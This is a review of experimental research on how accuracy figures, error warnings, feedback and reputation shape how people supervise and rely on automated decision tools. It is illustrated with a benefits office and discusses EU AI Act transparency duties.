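If a vendor tests its software on files in which half the payments are wrong, it can truthfully report that nine in ten flags are right. In an office where 1% of payments are wrong, eleven in twelve of the same software's flags would be false. An office therefore has to calculate predictive values from its own cases, or at least from its own base rate.

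Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which kind of figure helps people most. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while also looking for a person in photos from simulated drones, but they could see only one of the two displays at a time. A detector called out "Danger" if it found somebody and otherwise stayed silent. Each student learned one kind of figure about the detector, practised calculating it, and could see the values on the screen throughout. All of them worked with two detectors, one that was right 74% of the time and one that was right 90% of the time.

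| Figures the students had | Silences accepted without checking (weaker / better detector) | Total score (weaker / better detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

When the detector stayed silent, it was right 92% of the time in the weaker version and 97% in the better one, so most checks of a silence were unnecessary. Students who had the predictive values made the fewest of these checks. Those who had the hit and correct rejection rates kept leaving the joystick to look at the photos, and had the lowest total scores. The kind of figure mainly affected how well students did the joystick task. It made no significant difference to how much they trusted the detector, how often they accepted a "Danger" without looking, or how accurately they found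 people in the photos. Total scores did not differ significantly between the predictive-value group and the overall-accuracy group. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against giving supervisors hit rates than for choosing predictive values over a plain accuracy figure.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so students should check 8% of silences if 92% are right. That is doubtful, because a student could not know which 8% to check. If all silences look alike, checking is worthwhile either for all of them or for none. In a benefits office, files differ, so an officer can limit her checks to the all-clears that seem odd.

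The students also had to estimate how often the photos contained a person, and they got percentages instead of counts. Du and colleagues note that people reason more accurately with *natural frequencies*, which are counts out of a stated total. The manager could describe the benefits software's record that way: "Out of 1,000 files, the software flags about 140. About 45 of those payments are wrong and about 95 are correct. It clears the other 860 files, and about 5 of those contain an error." This is longer than "90% accurate", but the officers don't have to do the calculation themselves.

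### When the kind of mistake changes

A tool's overall accuracy can stay the same while the kinds of mistakes it makes change. Designers can set a detector to raise the alarm more readily, so that it misses fewer targets but gives more false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people look for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. Software drew a box around anything it identified as a mine. At its cautious setting, which drew fewer boxes, it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the other setting, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Both settings were right for 83% of the images, but 87% of the boxes marked a real mine at the cautious setting, compared with 79% at the other.

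One group heard before each round which setting the software was using and how many false alarms to expect, and the other group heard neither. The informed group trusted the software *more* (p = .040). The information also helped them keep their own threshold for reporting a mine roughly steady when the software's threshold moved, whereas uninformed people reported more mines when the software did. It did not help them tell mines from other objects. Both groups were worse at that with the software at its alarm-prone setting than in a later round without it, after some practice.

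The script for the informed group also shows how easily such a figure can mislead. It gave the false-alarm rate as 24% of trials, but the software gave false alarms on 24% of the trials *without a mine*, or 12% of all trials. Anyone who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. The wording of a percentage should make clear what it is a percentage of.

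### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

An office can state its chosen figure as a success rate or an error rate. The two mean the same, but people often judge something more favourably when they hear about its successes, an effect psychologists call *attribute framing*. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate.

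Vicente and Matute describe the earlier evidence on automated tools as mixed. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that people used a tool for finding a signal letter among other letters differently when told it was 80% correct than when told it was 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) used the Desert Survival Problem, an exercise about what would be most useful to someone stranded in a desert. Some people read that the AI was 80% accurate, some that it had a 20% error rate, and some read no figure. People who read either figure trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its suggestions than people who read none, but trust and acceptance did not differ between the two wordings.

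Vicente and Matute's first experiment compared the same three conditions among 175 students in Spain. The students imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease by whether most of the cells were dark or light. They saw an AI's recommendation for the first 60 samples and worked alone on the last 25. The AI was wrong about the ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells and right about the other 50, so its real error rate was 16.7%. The researchers rounded this to 20% in the messages.

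| Message | Students | Wrong recommendations accepted | Same mistake later, without the AI | Estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% … are wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% … are correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The averages fall in the order the researchers expected, but the statistical support is weak. They divided the critical samples into three blocks of five, two with the AI and one without. Students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than students who were given no figure, but only in the second block (p = .022). Students who read "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either group (p = .997 against the "20% wrong" group, corrected for multiple comparisons).

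The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that emphasising the risk of error, "more than its accuracy", made people less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The results don't support that comparison. In the second block, "20% wrong" did significantly better than no figure and "80% correct" did not (p = .262), but this doesn't establish whether the two wordings differ in effect. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the true difference in wrong recommendations accepted could be anywhere from 5 percentage points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 points in favour of "20% wrong".

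The overall difference between the three groups while the AI was on was no longer significant (p = .068) when the researchers accounted for the type of mistake the AI made, which further weakens the finding. The AI mistakenly called a healthy sample diseased for some students and a diseased sample healthy for others. Students followed the mistake more often when it was a false positive.

The students who got no accuracy figure came closest to estimating the AI's true error rate, yet they accepted the most wrong recommendations. Knowing roughly how often the tool erred evidently did not help them notice when it did. Those who read "80% correct" gave the highest estimates of the error rate, and their estimates also varied most. Some of them may have confused the share of wrong recommendations with the share of right ones.

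An office choosing between the two wordings can still reasonably state the error rate. That wording did no worse on any measure of decisions, and it did not make students reject good advice. In all three groups, they misclassified only 1% to 2% of the samples that the AI got right. But the task was so easy that they had little reason to doubt those recommendations. In harder work, where correct outputs often look doubtful, the same warning might lead people to reject more of them.

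### A figure matters most when it is a surprise

Kim and Song's result suggests that people assume a tool is more than 80% accurate until told otherwise. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested people's expectations more directly, in an experiment on lie detection. Participants read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them lied. They picked the honest contestant in each transcript, with money at stake, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers sorted guesses by GPT-4, a language model, into sets that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only some participants knew the AI's accuracy.

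When the AI was 60% accurate, people's final answers were better than their own first answers, and knowing its accuracy made little difference. When it was 20% accurate, people who did not know its accuracy did significantly worse than they had alone, while those who knew relied on it less and avoided the decline. When it was 40% accurate, people did not improve, whether or not they knew its accuracy.

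Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be. They conclude that people relied too much on the weaker AIs entirely because they expected those AIs to be better. The 60% AI was about as good as people expected, so they had no reason to change what they did when they saw its accuracy figure. This fits the simple rule for when a check is worthwhile: an introduction can affect checking only if it changes the supervisor's estimate of the tool's error rate.

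It may also explain why disclosure lowered trust in Kim and Song's experiments but raised it among the people looking for mines. Someone who reads "80% accurate" before using a tool may have expected near perfection, while someone who keeps seeing boxes around rocks may find the software more acceptable after learning that it was deliberately set to give false alarms. Neither experiment tested this explanation. A manager can still use it by asking officers, before the briefing, how often they think the tool is wrong. If their guesses are already close to the real rate, the figure alone will probably change little.

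### Warnings without a figure

Many tools come with a general disclaimer instead of a figure. Vicente and Matute tested one in their second experiment, with 198 online participants and nearly the same task. Everyone read that AI diagnostic systems can help to reduce human error. Half also read that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. The participants who read this warning accepted about 17% of the AI's wrong recommendations, while the others accepted about 30%. After the AI was switched off, the warned group repeated its mistake in about 14% of cases and the other group in about 28%. The difference between the groups over the whole task was significant (p = .005).

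The third experiment repeated this with 243 new participants and added a group that never saw recommendations. Participants also saw a notice showing whether the AI was on or off. This time the warning hardly helped while the AI was on.

| Group | Participants | Errors on critical samples, AI on | Errors on critical samples, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| AI, no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
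| No AI at any time | 78 | 4% | 6% |

*(The group without AI classified both sets of samples unaided.)*

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people from picking up the AI's bias. Once the AI was off, unwarned participants differed significantly from those who had never used it, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the inference is weak for the same reason as in the first experiment.

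Across the second and third experiments, weighted by number of participants, the warning lowered over-reliance by about 8 percentage points. A rough margin of error puts the true effect between 1 and 16 points. That would be a good result for a sentence or two of text, but it is small compared with the effect of the AI itself. In the third experiment, warned people with a faulty AI made eight times as many errors on the critical samples as people who had no AI.

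### Telling supervisors to check, or that they are responsible

A warning can also include instructions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, most of them psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's fit. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the dashboard's second level, which held details of each applicant's education and experience. A third level held a transcript of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

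One group read only instructions for using the dashboard. A second group also read how the AI produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. The text said that the participants were therefore responsible for the selection and would have to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

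The error warning increased checking, but only on some measures. For the first job, warned participants opened 15 detailed second-level pages on average, compared with 8 in the group without a warning. They did not spend significantly more time or click significantly more often. For the second job, the significant differences were all at the third level, where warned participants spent 32 seconds and the other group spent 15. But the dashboard's mistakes were visible only at the second level. Warned participants were told to check "all relevant information" but not where errors were likely, so some of their extra effort went into reading chatbot transcripts that could not reveal the mistakes.

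Warned participants did not choose significantly better applicants. For the first job, they picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants, compared with 4.10 for participants who saw no warning. For the second job, the averages were 4.39 and 4.46. With scores this close to the maximum and about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. But warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72. This could be a problem for managers, because officers who feel they have checked carefully may be less inclined to look again.

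The message about responsibility did not significantly change participants' checking or choices, though those who read it reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues had expected it to, because in an earlier flight-simulator study people who were responsible for overall performance checked the automation more and made better decisions. A sentence about data protection law may be weaker than real accountability. The participants had been told they would have to justify their choices, but nothing depended on how well they did so.

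Across all groups, people who opened more second-level pages chose better applicants, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49. Checking more may have improved their choices, or conscientious or able participants may have both checked more and chosen better. Either way, the warning did not reliably lead people to open the pages that mattered.

### Longer explanations of risk

If a short disclaimer is too vague, an office could explain the risks at length. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the two approaches in a study of 500 American adults and chatbot answers to health questions. The comparison group of 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below the chat. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each of which explained a risk and gave an example conversation, with a note on what was wrong with the answer. The cards covered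 either the general risks of language models or those specific to health, and some participants also read about the features of the models that cause these risks. Everyone then read the same five conversations about topics such as diabetes and loneliness.

People who had seen the cards trusted chatbots less for health information, with an average of 2.73 on a five-point scale against 3.13, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general cards did, even though both used health examples. Explaining what causes the risks made no significant difference (p = .071).

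The cards also made people less likely to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. People preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship, and the cards did not change that.

Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, which is not a significant difference, though the effect varied with how much people already knew about AI. Many participants wrote that they had learned to be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Some drew conclusions that went beyond the cards. One participant who read an example about privacy concluded that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

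Lower trust is not always an improvement. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people relied on right answers and rejected wrong ones, and no professional had checked the answers in the five conversations. The experiment therefore can't show whether people's trust moved closer to matching the chatbots' reliability. It also can't show whether the warning "AI can make mistakes" helps, because every group received it.

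The participants' comments may be the most useful part for the benefits office. Officers who have read three pages about the risks of AI will probably agree that they should check its output, but they still need to know which document to open and what to compare. An instruction such as "Add up the last three pay slips and compare the total with the tool's income figure" gives them that detail, which "verify important information" leaves out.

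### What European law requires supervisors to know

The European Union's AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, which include tools for selecting job applicants and for deciding who gets public benefits. Article 13 requires the provider to give the organisation using the system instructions that include its level of accuracy, how the provider measured it, and known circumstances that may affect it. Article 14, as Vicente and Matute summarise it, requires the system's design to enable the people who supervise it to understand its strengths and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.

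These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 13 doesn't specify which accuracy figure the provider should give. A provider that reports 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has disclosed the tool's accuracy, but in the format that worked worst for the students in the drone experiment. The provider may be unable to state predictive values because it doesn't know how common wrong payments are in a particular office. Somebody at the office has to convert the figures into predictive values before the officers see them.

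Awareness of over-reliance, which Article 14 asks for, is also a weak safeguard by itself. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85% of the warned participants who used the AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its recommendations. Those who had noticed errors estimated the error rate at 20% on average, close to the true 16.7%. By most standards they understood the tool's limitations and would have passed a company's quiz on them, but the warned group still accepted about a third of the tool's wrong recommendations.

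The most promising part of the law may be the duty to disclose the circumstances that affect accuracy, because supervisors can use that information to decide which outputs to check. None of the experiments here that measured people's decisions tested this kind of disclosure. Participants learned how often the tool was wrong, or that it could be wrong, but never which kinds of case it got wrong. In the tissue experiments, all the AI's errors were on one kind of sample, so a single sentence could have told participants where to expect them.

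An office can test its warning about self-employed households by planting errors in their cases, as long as it also plants some in the cases of ordinary wage earners. If the warned officers catch more errors among the self-employed than officers who heard only the overall error rate, and as many among the wage earners, the warning is worth keeping. If they catch fewer among the wage earners, the warning has only shifted their attention from wage earners to the self-employed, and the office would have to weigh the extra errors caught against the extra errors missed.

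## How long an introduction lasts once people use the tool

When the manager says the tool is wrong one time in ten, the officer has only the manager's word for it. A week later she may have checked fifty of its outputs herself. How much the introduction still affects her depends on how she learns from those cases and whether she finds out how they ended.

*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (Barg-Walkow and Rogers, 2016) reports two experiments on how false introductions wear off, one lasting two days and the other four. Participants did two tasks at once with help from an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. Some were told it was 90% reliable, some 75%, and some 60%. At the start, people expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90% no longer differed from the true figure. Those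 told 60% kept underestimating the aid's reliability until the end of both experiments. Yet the groups used the aid in much the same way, and their use generally stayed level or increased.

### How people learn a tool's reliability

A simple model of this learning is the *delta rule*. Each time a person finds out whether an output was right, she moves her estimate of the tool's reliability a fixed fraction of the way toward that outcome:

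new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 100% if the tool was right and 0% if it was wrong, and α is the *learning rate*. Suppose two officers with a learning rate of 0.05 start with estimates of 90% and 60%. If the tool gets the first case right, their estimates rise to 90.5% and 62%. If it gets the case wrong, they fall to 85.5% and 57%. Either way, the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 28.5. After *n* outcomes, the gap is 30 × 0.95ⁿ points, however good or bad the tool is.

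People might instead treat the introduction as a number of past cases and average it with all the outcomes they have seen. If it counts for as much as 20 cases, the gap after *n* outcomes is 30 × 20 / (20 + *n*) points. This is a simple form of Bayesian learning.

| Outcomes seen | Gap under the delta rule | Gap under the Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 15 points |
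| 50 | 2 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 5 points |

The Bayesian average weights every case equally, so the introduction's influence fades slowly. Under the delta rule, the introduction loses weight along with the old cases, but the estimate never settles. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the estimate keeps drifting about 5 points either side of 90%, because a single error lowers it by 4.5 points.

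Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) tracked this learning one outcome at a time. Students classified vessels on a maritime display, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it and learned the right answer. After each vessel, they estimated the chance that the automation would get the next one right. In one experiment, the automation was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other over the first 40 vessels, and 75% for both groups after that. In two others, its reliability for some groups jumped between 95% and 55%, or fell from 90% to as little as 30% and then recovered. Nobody warned the students of these changes. On average, their estimates moved toward the true reliability but lagged behind and never quite reached it. The latest outcome had a large effect on their estimates.

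Of seven learning models fitted to the estimates of 240 of these students, a two-speed delta rule did best in seven of the eight experimental conditions. In this model, a person keeps a slow-moving estimate and a fast-moving one. She normally uses the slow one, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by enough to suggest that the tool has changed. If the fast learning rate were 0.3, one error would cut the fast estimate from 90% to 63%.

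These averages combine people who learned in different ways. For most students, one model clearly fitted their answers better than the others. Among those students, the Bayesian average fitted best for no more than 9% in any condition, while between 7% and 47% showed no sign of learning. Some of those who showed none may not have been trying. An office should still expect a few supervisors to keep their first estimate long after their colleagues have revised theirs.

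### Why the low figure lasted longer

Neither model alone explains what Barg-Walkow and Rogers found, because both correct a figure 15 points too low as fast as one 15 points too high. The difference may arise because people underestimate imperfect automation whatever they have heard about it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that they often do, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and so give errors too much weight. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) likewise found that an automation failure changes people's trust more than a success does.

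The delta rule can include this if failures have a higher learning rate than successes, say 0.065 against 0.05. For an aid that is right 75% of the time, the estimate *r* then settles where the average rise balances the average fall:

0.75 × 0.05 × (1 − *r*) = 0.25 × 0.065 × *r*

This gives an *r* of about 70%. After 20 outcomes, someone who started at 90% would on average be down to 76%, almost exactly the true figure, while someone who started at 60% would be up to only 67%. The people who started high look well informed because their estimates are passing the true figure on the way down. With more experience, they too should end up a few points low. Barg-Walkow and Rogers did not find that, but a shortfall of 4 or 5 points is easy to miss.

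Expectations can also affect what people pay attention to. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) cites experiments in social psychology in which people sought out information that fitted their expectations and processed it more fully. A person who has heard that an aid is poor may notice and remember more of its errors.

Such different beliefs may have led to similar use because all three introductions implied error rates high enough to justify checking. The rates were 10%, 25% and 40%. In the benefits office, all three would be above the 5% break-even point for a normal day, so an officer would check the tool's output whichever figure she had heard. Or the second task may have left people too little time to act on their doubts. Either way, a manager who understates a tool's accuracy to make officers careful may give them a lasting false belief without getting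 any extra checking.

Introductions sometimes change behaviour for a while. Mayer and colleagues had 60 younger and 60 older adults run a simulated warehouse. Participants matched package labels while software alerted them whenever a truck was full. They could check the truck themselves, but they had to stop matching labels to do it. Some heard a description that raised their expectations of the software and others heard one that lowered them, but the software was right 90% of the time for everyone. During the first 40 trucks, which took about 20 minutes, younger adults who had heard the favourable description relied on the software more. The difference was gone during the next 40. Older adults showed no significant effect at any stage.

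The timing roughly fits the delta rule. In a preliminary study, students expected the software to work as intended 95% or 72% of the time, depending on which description they heard. With a learning rate of 0.05, that 23-point gap would shrink to 3 points after 40 outcomes. In an earlier pilot with a different simulation, the effect seemed to last through 120 events, but only 13 people remained in the analysis.

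As the descriptions lost their effect, people's behavior depended more on the kind of error they encountered. For half the participants the software sometimes gave false alerts, and for the other half it sometimes missed a full truck. By the third set of 40 trucks, younger adults in the false-alert group complied with 35% of alerts, compared with 72% in the other group. But the two groups relied on the software's silence about equally, even though it was always right for the false-alert group and sometimes wrong for the other. People apparently learned about the software mainly from its alerts. If officers learn the same way, they will soon know how often flags are false but will still have only a vague idea of the errors the tool fails to flag. The introduction's information about missed errors may therefore stay useful for longer.

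### When the stated figure and the observed record disagree

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, compared the effects of a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw in use. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in 40 real speed dates wanted to see their partner again. After making each prediction, people saw the model's prediction and could change their own. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, while others had read no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed each person's own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

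Before that screen, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more than the others did. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when it contradicted theirs. After the screen, it accounted for 1.4%, which was still statistically significant.

How much the stated accuracy continued to influence people also depended on the accuracy they observed. In a second experiment, 757 people read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. When the screen showed that the model had been right every time, people who had read 90% still followed it more than those who had read 60%. When the screen showed 55% accuracy, the stated figure no longer made a significant difference. But in a third experiment, where the stated figures were 50% and 90%, they affected how much people followed the model at every level of observed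 accuracy, including 55%. A large enough difference between introductions can evidently still influence people after they see the model perform poorly, at least over 20 further decisions.

These results probably overstate how long the effect of a single briefing would last, because people saw the stated figure again beside every prediction. They also got their evidence as one summary. A manager can provide a similar summary by telling officers every month how many of the tool's flags turned out to be right, so they don't have to work it out from memory.

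Yin and colleagues also explored how people judged the model's record, and their data fit the idea that people trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. If that is right, exaggerating a tool's accuracy can make people trust it less than they would have based on its actual record alone.

### When supervisors never learn the outcome

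A supervisor who accepts every output without checking, and hears nothing more about the cases, has nothing to learn from. Her *n* stays at zero in both learning models, so after 5,000 cases she still believes what the introduction led her to believe on the first day. If she learns the outcome of one case in ten, she has only five outcomes after 50 cases. Under the delta rule, two officers who began 30 points apart would still be 23 points apart after five outcomes.

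A belief that a tool is accurate can also persist because it stops people from checking. Suppose the tool is wrong 10% of the time and checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5%. An officer who has heard that the rate is 2% does not check, so she never discovers that it is five times as high. An officer who has heard that it is 20% does check, and within a few weeks she finds that the tool is better than she thought. Without other feedback, an introduction that overstates the tool's accuracy therefore has a lasting effect, while the effect of one that understates it fades, which is the reverse of what Barg-Walkow and Rogers found.

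Feedback from outside the office may not help much, because households have a reason to appeal when the office wrongly cuts their payments but little reason to report being paid too much. An officer who hears only about appeals will learn of wrongful cuts months late and won't learn of overpayments.

Without feedback, people can seem to have learned how accurate a tool is when they may not have. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* by Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), 80 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, in a ratio of 51 to 49. They gave an answer, saw an aid's answer and could switch, but did not find out which answer was right. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Stated trust stayed flat in both groups, but switching tended to rise as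 the aid improved and fall as it declined. The trends differed significantly between the groups, though neither was significant alone.

Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. Dependence may also have changed without any learning, because a good aid's answer differs from a person's mostly when the person is wrong, and people who are wrong probably feel less sure and switch more readily. If officers accept more of an updated tool's corrections, their manager can't conclude from this that they have noticed the improvement.

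### Early and late errors

Two officers who see the same number of errors in a different order can end up with different estimates, because the delta rule gives later errors more weight. Over 14 cases with a learning rate of 0.05, an error in the first case affects the final estimate about half as much as an error in the last. With a learning rate of 0.3, it has about 1% as much effect.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied when an AI's error appeared. Their 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which was serious or minor and came first, last or somewhere in between. Trust depended on the timing and severity of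 the error as well as on accuracy, and the order of outputs mattered most where the stakes were low. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by arranging outputs so that the last one is correct. However, participants rated their trust just after the last image, so the experiment can't show whether a late error would still weigh more a week later.

Freel and colleagues review earlier studies that disagree about whether early or late errors reduce trust more. In one study, a robot that failed at the end of a task lost more trust than one that failed earlier. In another, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors reduced trust more when they came at the beginning. The delta rule can't produce the second result. It might occur because a bad first experience changes how people use a tool. For example, they might stop reading its output and so miss its later successes.

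First impressions also mattered in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* by Holland and Neyedli (2025), which used the colour task again but told participants the right answer after every image. Participants who started when the aid was most reliable trusted it more throughout, even as its accuracy fell to chance, and trust did not follow reliability in either group. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the test has 452 degrees of freedom for 80 participants, which implies that it treated repeated measurements of the same person as coming from different people.

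This seems to conflict with the vessel experiments, where people also got feedback and did adjust. The different questions the studies asked may explain the conflict. Hutchinson and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that the next output would be right, whereas Holland and Neyedli asked how far people agreed that they could trust the system. An officer may know that the tool has often been wrong this week and still call it trustworthy.

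### Hearing about failures and meeting them

An introduction can also have a lasting effect by changing how people react to later errors. Mayer and colleagues describe a study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) in which some pilots heard in advance that an automated system was imperfect. After it made errors, they reduced their reliance on it less than pilots who had heard nothing. A warning can thus keep people from overreacting to a useful tool's first mistake.

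People who first use a tool when it makes no errors can become worse at noticing its later failures. In an experiment by Chappell (1997), also described by Mayer and colleagues, some people practised for a day with automation that never failed. The next day everyone used a version that was 90% reliable, and those who had practised were less likely to detect its first failures than those who were new to it. A vendor's demonstration that shows only successes may have the same effect on officers.

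*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) compared being told about an aid's failures with experiencing them. In the study, 24 people supervised a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone knew that the aid could be wrong, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

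The office could train officers on the same kinds of past errors that it would plant in a test. Like planted errors, these make the tool seem worse than it is. If 5 of 20 practice cases contain an error, an officer who learns from outcomes will estimate an error rate closer to 25% than to the true 10%. The manager should give the true rate after the practice to correct that impression.

### When to repeat or correct an introduction

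Chance alone is a reason to repeat the figure early. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, about 12% of officers will find no errors in the first 20 outputs they check, and about 13% will find four or more. After a week or two, some officers will think the tool is perfect and others will think it is twice as bad as it is. Results pooled from the whole office vary much less by chance, so the manager can use them to correct both groups. Officers who rarely learn outcomes need these results regularly, since nothing else will correct them. Those who check often and see how their cases end need reminders less, as long as the tool stays the same.

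An update to the underlying model can make both the introduction and the officers' experience out of date. Suppose an officer has seen 400 outcomes from a tool that was right 90% of the time, and an update lowers its accuracy to 75%. If she weighs all outcomes equally, she will still estimate its accuracy at 88% after 50 more. Under the delta rule, her estimate will fall to 76%, but only if she sees those 50 outcomes. An officer who stopped checking because the old version was good will not notice the change. Announcing that a tool has become worse is therefore more urgent than announcing that it has become better.

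Even an update that improves overall accuracy can make an introduction wrong. If the new version handles self-employed households well but misreads shared rents, officers who follow the old warning will check the wrong files. The announcement of the update should identify the version it describes and the kinds of case the tool now handles differently, and give new figures based on the office's own cases. Until an audit produces those figures, the manager should withdraw the old ones and ask officers to check as many outputs as they did when the tool was new.

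## What a tool's reputation does: its source, its name, its endorsements and beliefs about AI

Before the officer opens her first case file, she may have heard that a neighbouring county loves the software, that a senior colleague vouches for it, or that it is "AI". A tool's *reputation* is what its supervisors believe about it because of what other people think of it or because of the kind of thing it is. It doesn't include figures about this particular tool or experience of its outputs, though these may later confirm or correct it.

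A reputation usually covers the whole tool. It may raise or lower the officer's estimate of how often the outputs are wrong, but it gives her no reason to suspect one file more than another. It can therefore move her override threshold, but it can improve her discrimination only indirectly, by leading her to open pay slips she would otherwise have left closed. An officer who uses a tool more because of its good name does not necessarily use it better.

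### Advice from people and advice from machines

Researchers call an adviser's perceived expertise *pedigree*. *Who's the real expert here?* varied the pedigree of human and automated advisers through written descriptions, as Madhavan and Wiegmann had done in 2007. Participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents. They tended to trust the human adviser more, though not in every condition.

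The preference for people over algorithms depends on the task. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Min Kyung Lee in which people read about workplace decisions made by a manager or by an algorithm. They trusted the algorithm less than the manager, and thought it less fair, for hiring and for evaluating someone's work. The differences were smaller and not significant for assigning and scheduling work. An officer might therefore welcome software for adding up pay slips, which resembles scheduling, but resent it for deciding whether to believe a claimant's explanation, which is more like hiring.

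People don't necessarily trust an AI's advice more when it comes through a person. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reis and colleagues (2024) compared advice from a human, from an AI and from a human who used an AI. People rated advice from the human who used an AI about the same as the AI's advice. They considered it less reliable than purely human advice and were less willing to follow it.

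These are mostly ratings, and the way people rate a source may not carry over to their decisions. Pearson and colleagues, for instance, found that the supposed source of guidance hardly changed how often people agreed with the guidance.

The source may matter more once the adviser has made a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when avoiding them is the wrong choice. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, cites this reaction, called *algorithm aversion*, as a reason why people override good advice in favour of their own judgement. People who expect software to be flawless may take a single error as proof that it is broken, whereas they know that a competent colleague sometimes makes mistakes.

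A good reputation gives people a higher initial estimate of a tool's reliability, so an error would lower that estimate more, even if people had no special expectations of machines. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05, an error lowers an estimate of 95% by 4.75 points and an estimate of 70% by only 3.5. A success raises the first estimate by 0.25 points and the second by 1.5. A manager who expects errors can reduce the drop by warning people beforehand, as happened with the pilots in the study by Wickens and colleagues.

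### What the tool is called

Langer and colleagues noticed that researchers use many names for similar systems. One team studying people's acceptance of AI in medicine had told participants about "a computer program", "a well-trained algorithm" and a computer "capable of artificial intelligence". In many experiments, participants learned almost nothing about the system except its name.

Langer and colleagues tested whether the name matters in two experiments, with 397 and 622 people. In the first, each participant saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". They rated how complex, controllable, familiar, tangible, competent and human-like the system was, and whether it or a person would be better at tasks such as medical diagnosis. The second experiment repeated Lee's workplace stories with different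 names for the system. The name changed how people perceived the system's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

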